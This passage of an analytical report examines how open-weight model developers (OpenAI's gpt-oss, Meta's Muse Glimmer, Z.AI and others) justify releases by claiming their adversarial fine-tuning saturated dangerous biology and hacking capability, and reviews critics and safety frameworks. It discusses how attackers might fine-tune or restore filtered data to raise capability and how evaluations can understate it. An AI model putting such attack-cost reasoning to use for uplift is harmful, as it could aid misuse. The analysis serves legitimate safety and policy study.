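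On hacking tasks, hiding the model's reasoning from the judge raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.75, and hiding its tool use raised it to 0.79. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has an advantage, since it can record everything the model writes, while outsiders testing a closed model often can't see the reasoning.

The method failed badly on the first reasoning models in early 2025, which worked in a new way. Using earlier models as references, the judge greatly underestimated their mathematical ability. Its squared error was 6.20 for them and 0.24 for other models released in the same period. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only about halved the error, so the length of the new transcripts did not fully explain it.

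Malicious fine-tuning could cause a similar problem if it changes both how a model works and how well it performs, and the researchers did not test models trained in this way. Even an accurate prediction would cover only what the model can do on harder tasks with its present training and tools. A developer could use it to detect a gain in skill that a saturated test no longer shows, but would still need further elicitation to find out how much more skill an attacker could add.

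## How developers have used saturation claims in release decisions

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 after concluding that an attacker could not fine-tune it to the High threshold. That conclusion depends on saturated elicitation, though OpenAI didn't use the term. If an attacker could draw out much more dangerous capability than OpenAI's team did, the tuned model's scores would understate the danger. Other developers have mostly justified their open releases with reasons that don't involve retraining the model.

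### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) first reports that the model as released stayed below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in AI self-improvement. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

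The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews such evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, answered no to the first question. It concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High even after "robust fine-tuning" with a training system that OpenAI calls field-leading. OpenAI also answered no to the second question, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss.

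The reasoning has four steps:

1. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss did not reach High.
2. An attacker could not get much further than OpenAI did.
3. So an attacker could not bring gpt-oss to High.
4. In biology, other open models are nearly as capable, so the release adds little to what attackers already have.

OpenAI supports step 2, the claim of saturation, mainly by citing the strength of its own tools. It used the RL system behind its o-series models, and it considers this kind of RL the most suitable method for an attacker. Wallace and colleagues add that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has, which helps them estimate an upper bound on what a novice could gain. This is reassuring about novices who work alone, but not about those who download a version that experts have already tuned.

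In another version of the card, OpenAI describes a more modest standard, writing that a rigorous assessment should test "a reasonable range of ways" a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. A developer could meet that standard and still be wrong about step 2, because the attacker may use a method outside the range. OpenAI has understandably kept the tuned models private, so outsiders can check step 2 only by repeating the work on the original weights.

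### Which steps need saturation

The first three steps compare gpt-oss with a fixed level of danger, and step 4 compares it with rival models. Incomplete elicitation affects the two comparisons differently. Suppose gpt-oss scores g and its best open rival scores r, and better elicitation would add u points to gpt-oss and v points to the rival. The real lead of gpt-oss is:

(g + u) − (r + v) = (g − r) + (u − v)

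If the scores are 65 and 63 and each model has 8 points still to gain, the lead is 2 points whether or not those points are added. Against a fixed threshold of 70, however, a model that passes at 65 would fail at 73 once they are added. Step 4 can therefore hold despite poor elicitation if it is about equally poor for both models. Since OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss, v is probably larger than u.

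Cost could still give gpt-oss an advantage that the scores don't show. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that gpt-oss is faster and cheaper to run than the models OpenAI compared it with. It uses about 5 billion parameters for each token, against 22 billion for the largest Qwen 3. If the cost of a token rises in proportion, an attacker could make about four attempts with gpt-oss for the price of one with Qwen 3. Mowshowitz is not sure that this matters for malicious use.

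OpenAI asked about rival models only in biology, so the case for releasing the model despite its hacking skill has no step 4.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from High | Probably small, since OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent as High | Larger, since OpenAI judged o3 to be well below High |
| How OpenAI describes its elicitation | "Maximum", designed to test the upper bound | Scores are likely lower bounds |
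| Comparison with other open models | Yes | No |

If step 2 fails in biology, OpenAI can fall back on step 4, but it has no such fallback in hacking. The hacking decision may still be right if the model is far enough below the High threshold, but it then depends on that distance, which OpenAI has not published. For self-improvement, OpenAI relied on distance alone. Wallace and colleagues did no fine-tuning in that area because the model was not close to High and they thought incremental training was unlikely to raise its capability much.

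The remark about lower bounds begins with "As always", so OpenAI may have carried it over from its reports on closed models. An underestimate does less damage with a closed model, because the developer can add safeguards once it notices the mistake.

The biology elicitation also does not appear to have been "maximum", because OpenAI used small training sets and simple scaffolds and did not try restoring the biology documents that had been filtered out.

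Computing costs would not prevent an attacker from restoring the documents. According to the model card, the training run for gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, or $6.3 million at an assumed $3 an hour. An attacker with $1 million could buy about 330,000 hours, or 16% of the original run, and continuing to train on a selection of biology documents might need much less. Finding the documents and knowing how to use them would be harder.

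### A fixed limit and a moving one

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's two questions as an absolute limit (the model must not reach High) and a relative one (the release must not make things substantially worse). He thinks this is the right rule, provided that a different answer would really have stopped the release.

He worries that the relative limit rises as less careful developers release stronger models, because everyone else is then allowed to do the same. Suppose the absolute limit is 70, the best open model scores 52, and each new release is allowed to beat the previous best by 3 points. The sixth release could reach 70, where the absolute limit would block it.

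That works only if the scores are accurate. If every developer's elicitation misses 8 points, the fourth release has a measured score of 64 and a real one of 72. The fourth and fifth releases are then both over the absolute limit, but the rule doesn't stop anyone until the sixth. An industry that uses both limits still needs good elicitation, because only the absolute limit can stop scores from rising with each release.

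Mowshowitz also doubted OpenAI's answer to the second question, because one of the biology charts seemed to him to show a potentially substantial jump, though the gap was smaller on other tests. In one version of the card, OpenAI claims that existing open models in their default state come close to the *fine-tuned* gpt-oss on most tests. In the other, it claims only that another open model scores at or near gpt-oss, without specifying which version of gpt-oss. The first claim is stronger, and three of the four biology tests in the paper by Wallace and colleagues roughly support it. On the fourth, TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was significantly ahead of other open models even before malicious fine-tuning.

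Mowshowitz quotes two other early readers who praised the process more than the conclusion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the company credit for fine-tuning the model and for publishing which of its reviewers' recommendations it had rejected. He also said that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, failed to keep the commitment and then quietly removed it. David Manheim thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar".

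### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, doubted that OpenAI's tests had ruled out High capability in biology. He thought there was about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect fit OpenAI's description of High, and a 35% chance that o3 would.

These numbers weaken the argument that gpt-oss is safe because it ranks below o3. Assuming gpt-oss could be High only if o3 is too, Greenblatt's figures imply that if OpenAI misjudged o3, there is about a 71% chance (25 / 35) that gpt-oss is also High.

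Greenblatt was less critical of the elicitation. He thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job for a low-to-moderate effort, meaning one without a substantial research programme on eliciting biological skill. An attacker might still do better. But he objected mainly to step 1, since he thought a model with the measured level of skill might already count as High. Perfect elicitation would not answer that objection, because OpenAI defines High in biology as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, and a test score doesn't show how much a novice would gain.

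Because OpenAI has not disclosed its biology thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether Greenblatt would set them differently or expects an attacker to get further.

He accepted most of step 4. He thought the tests were fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss is not much more useful for biological attacks than other open models. But he also thought the overall level of risk matters more than this comparison if developers are to avoid a race to the bottom.

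Greenblatt was also unsure whether filtering the training data had worked. He saw no clear drop in the model's biology scores, even in virology, where he would have hoped for one. His best guess was that the filtering did very little, though he gave a 40% chance that it had a big effect.

If OpenAI's filtering removed a lot of dangerous skill, an attacker who restored the documents might recover it, and OpenAI did not test that in its fine-tuning. If the filtering removed little skill, an attacker would gain little by restoring them, but the filtering is not much of a safeguard. The comparison with o4-mini suggests that the filtering removed little skill, at least for the biology text that OpenAI reduced by about half.

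Despite these doubts about OpenAI's safety claim, Greenblatt tentatively supported the release. He guessed that it would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, which is a very rough estimate, but that it would save more lives in the longer term. One benefit he mentioned was that safety researchers could study the model.

### The view that gpt-oss is weaker than it looks

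A commenter replying to Greenblatt took the opposite view, arguing that OpenAI had optimised gpt-oss for well-known benchmarks and that it did much worse on private or unusual ones, sometimes below Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters. They also thought it invented facts so often that it would be little use to an attacker, and put the risk at close to zero. Greenblatt found this plausible and added that rival open models were probably optimised for benchmarks too, which would affect the comparison with them.

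OpenAI's figures support the complaint that gpt-oss invents facts. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, the model answered 17% correctly and 78% incorrectly. On questions about people, 49% of its answers were false, compared with 36% for o4-mini. But OpenAI ran both tests without a browser, which an attacker would presumably use, and it notes that looking things up tends to reduce such errors.

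Poor results in outside tests may also come from poor elicitation. Mowshowitz mentions reports that many people had set gpt-oss up wrongly, and OpenAI warns that the model needs the right chat format to perform at its best. If an outside tester gets 40 from a model that scores 55 when properly configured, the shortfall comes from the set-up. A sceptic who wants to show that gpt-oss is harmless must, like OpenAI, rule out that someone else could get more from it.

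Another commenter, who had worked in a laboratory, pointed out that growing a virus or a cell culture takes manual skills that are hard to write down, such as handling a pipette without contaminating the sample. This limits every biology test in the dispute, because written tests cover only some of what an attacker needs. A model could beat the experts on these tests and still leave a novice unable to do the work.

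### Meta's Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on 10 August 2026. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, its much stronger closed model, and designed it to run on consumer hardware. Meta says in the model card, reproduced by the fine-tuning software maker Unsloth, that Muse Glimmer falls outside the company's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, as a precaution, and rated its risk "moderate or lower" in chemistry and biology, hacking, and loss of control.

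For chemistry and biology, Meta compared the model with other open models. The last column gives Muse Spark's results from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| HPCT | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| VCT | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
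| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% | 87.3% |

Meta concludes that Muse Glimmer is about as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open models, so it is unlikely to enable new threats. This is the same argument as OpenAI's step 4. Meta also tested the model on the steps most likely to hold an attacker back, and the results supported the same rating. The card doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning, and Meta offers no evidence that an attacker couldn't improve the model.

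The table supports the comparison with Kimi K3, which scores higher than Muse Glimmer on all six tests. But Kimi K3's average is 70.3%, almost the same as Muse Spark's 70.2%, and Meta judged that Muse Spark would be "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards. If these tests are a fair guide, Kimi K3, Meta's open-weight baseline, may also be over the "high risk" threshold. In that case, being weaker than Kimi K3 means that Muse Glimmer adds little to the danger, but it could still be over the threshold.

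Muse Glimmer averages 62.1%, about 8 points below Muse Spark. In experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues, distillation closed about 40% of the gap to a stronger model. Closing the same share of this gap would add roughly 3 points, which suggests a determined attacker would still fall short of Muse Spark. However, the 40% figure comes from other models and tasks, and Meta could have measured the gain directly.

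Meta gave Muse Glimmer the same hacking rating as Muse Spark because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker, and did not rely on separate tests. Meta had based Muse Spark's rating mainly on the large gap between its skill and the level needed to automate serious attacks. For example, Muse Spark scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten attack scenarios. But Meta also cited Muse Spark's refusals and monitoring for misuse, neither of which protects a model that anyone can download and retrain.

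The inference is also incomplete, because Meta tested Muse Spark without fine-tuning it for hacking. To rule out attackers making Muse Glimmer dangerous, Meta needs to know that a *fine-tuned* Muse Glimmer would still be weaker than the Muse Spark it tested, or at least below the threshold.

Many people could afford to fine-tune Muse Glimmer. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), published on the day of the release, a light form of supervised fine-tuning fits on a single H100, and a light form of RL runs comfortably on eight. At $3 an hour each, eight H100s cost about $4,000 a week, well within the budget of OpenAI's attacker.

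### Other open releases

Wallace and colleagues name Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 among the earlier releases whose developers relied on refusal rates. Just before OpenAI's release, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reviewed the field for a Brussels think tank in *Beyond the Binary* and found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights. They warned that one company could release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another thought too dangerous to publish.

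| Release or developer | Adversarial fine-tuning | What the developer offered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Reported for biology and hacking | Tuned model below High, with similar open models already available in biology |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None reported | No public assessment against Meta's own framework, according to Özcan and colleagues |
| Meta, Muse Glimmer | None mentioned in the model card | Weaker than Muse Spark and than larger open models |
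| Mistral, as of July 2025 | None reported | A framework for moderating inputs, without further capability testing |
| Z.AI, GLM-5.3 | None mentioned in Z.AI's account of the release | Staged access, starting with vetted security partners |

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. If they are right, Google, Nvidia, Moonshot and DeepSeek had not reported any before releasing their own frontier open-weight models. These companies may have run tests they did not publish, but without a published test, outsiders have no saturation claim to examine. Mowshowitz complains that Meta and DeepSeek do not visibly ask what malicious fine-tuning could do to the models they release.

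The Chinese company Z.AI took a different approach with GLM-5.3. It let security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. This gives outsiders a chance to find a problem while the developer can still withhold the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence but does not say whether the partners could retrain the model. If they could only send it prompts, the staged release provided no evidence about step 2.

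### What the frameworks require

Tse and colleagues, from Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommend more than Z.AI reports having done. They call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open-weight release. They say the developer should measure what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights, rather than how the model behaves as released, and should set stricter thresholds than for a closed model.

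They describe four kinds of attacker, from ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. They also warn against treating these kinds separately, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else.

The framework is less clear about when a developer has tested enough. It states that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary testing. But the result is an upper bound only if the tester did at least as well as the attacker would, and the chapters on risk analysis and evaluation contain no method for showing that.

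Tse and colleagues also recommend only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for models well below the closed frontier. This saves effort on models that are probably harmless, but it could also let some models skip the hardest tests. Because the closed frontier keeps rising, a model with a fixed level of dangerous skill could qualify for lighter measures a year later only because other models had improved. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by asking developers to review whether small increases in risk have added up.

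The European Union's code of practice takes a similar position on the attacker, requiring that elicitation match potential misuse actors. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code is voluntary and covers both open and closed models. For open models, it emphasises safeguards before release and clear documentation, because the developer can't easily monitor misuse afterwards. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code.

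A claim of saturation should aim to show that the developer's fine-tuning brought out as much dangerous capability as an attacker could. To apply this standard to gpt-oss, a developer would have to decide whether the attacker can restore filtered data, build a better scaffold or wait two years for new methods. Two developers could decide differently and both believe they had met the standard.

Most company policies are vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the policy justifies that the developer's elicitation is comprehensive enough to match real attackers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework scored highest on that criterion, at 90%. Anthropic and Microsoft, which acknowledged the need to match attackers but gave no quantitative details, each scored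 75%. Five of the twelve developers scored zero.

OpenAI earned its score by describing several elicitation strategies with expertise, which a developer can do without saying how it would recognise that nothing important was left to elicit. Stelling and colleagues also scored written commitments, not their quality or what companies do in practice, so a developer could score highly while using a small training set and a simple scaffold.

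Microsoft's policy commits the company to re-evaluating models at least every six months, partly to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. For a closed model, this partly addresses the problem that attackers' methods improve, since the company can respond to what it finds. Once the weights are public, the developer can only use the results to prepare for its next release.

Some companies also build the relative limit into their policies. Google DeepMind's revised framework allows it to justify a deployment on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors, and one of Meta's thresholds applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Stelling and colleagues warn that such rules could let standards fall across the industry, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they cite, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its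 competitors use weaker safeguards.

The policies also give outsiders little power to challenge a developer's judgement that it has done enough. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group, but note that OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the group. All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Similarly, METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account of the gpt-oss review.

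Vague wording could soon have legal consequences. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a developer has promised only "robust" elicitation, a regulator would first have to establish how much elicitation that promise required.
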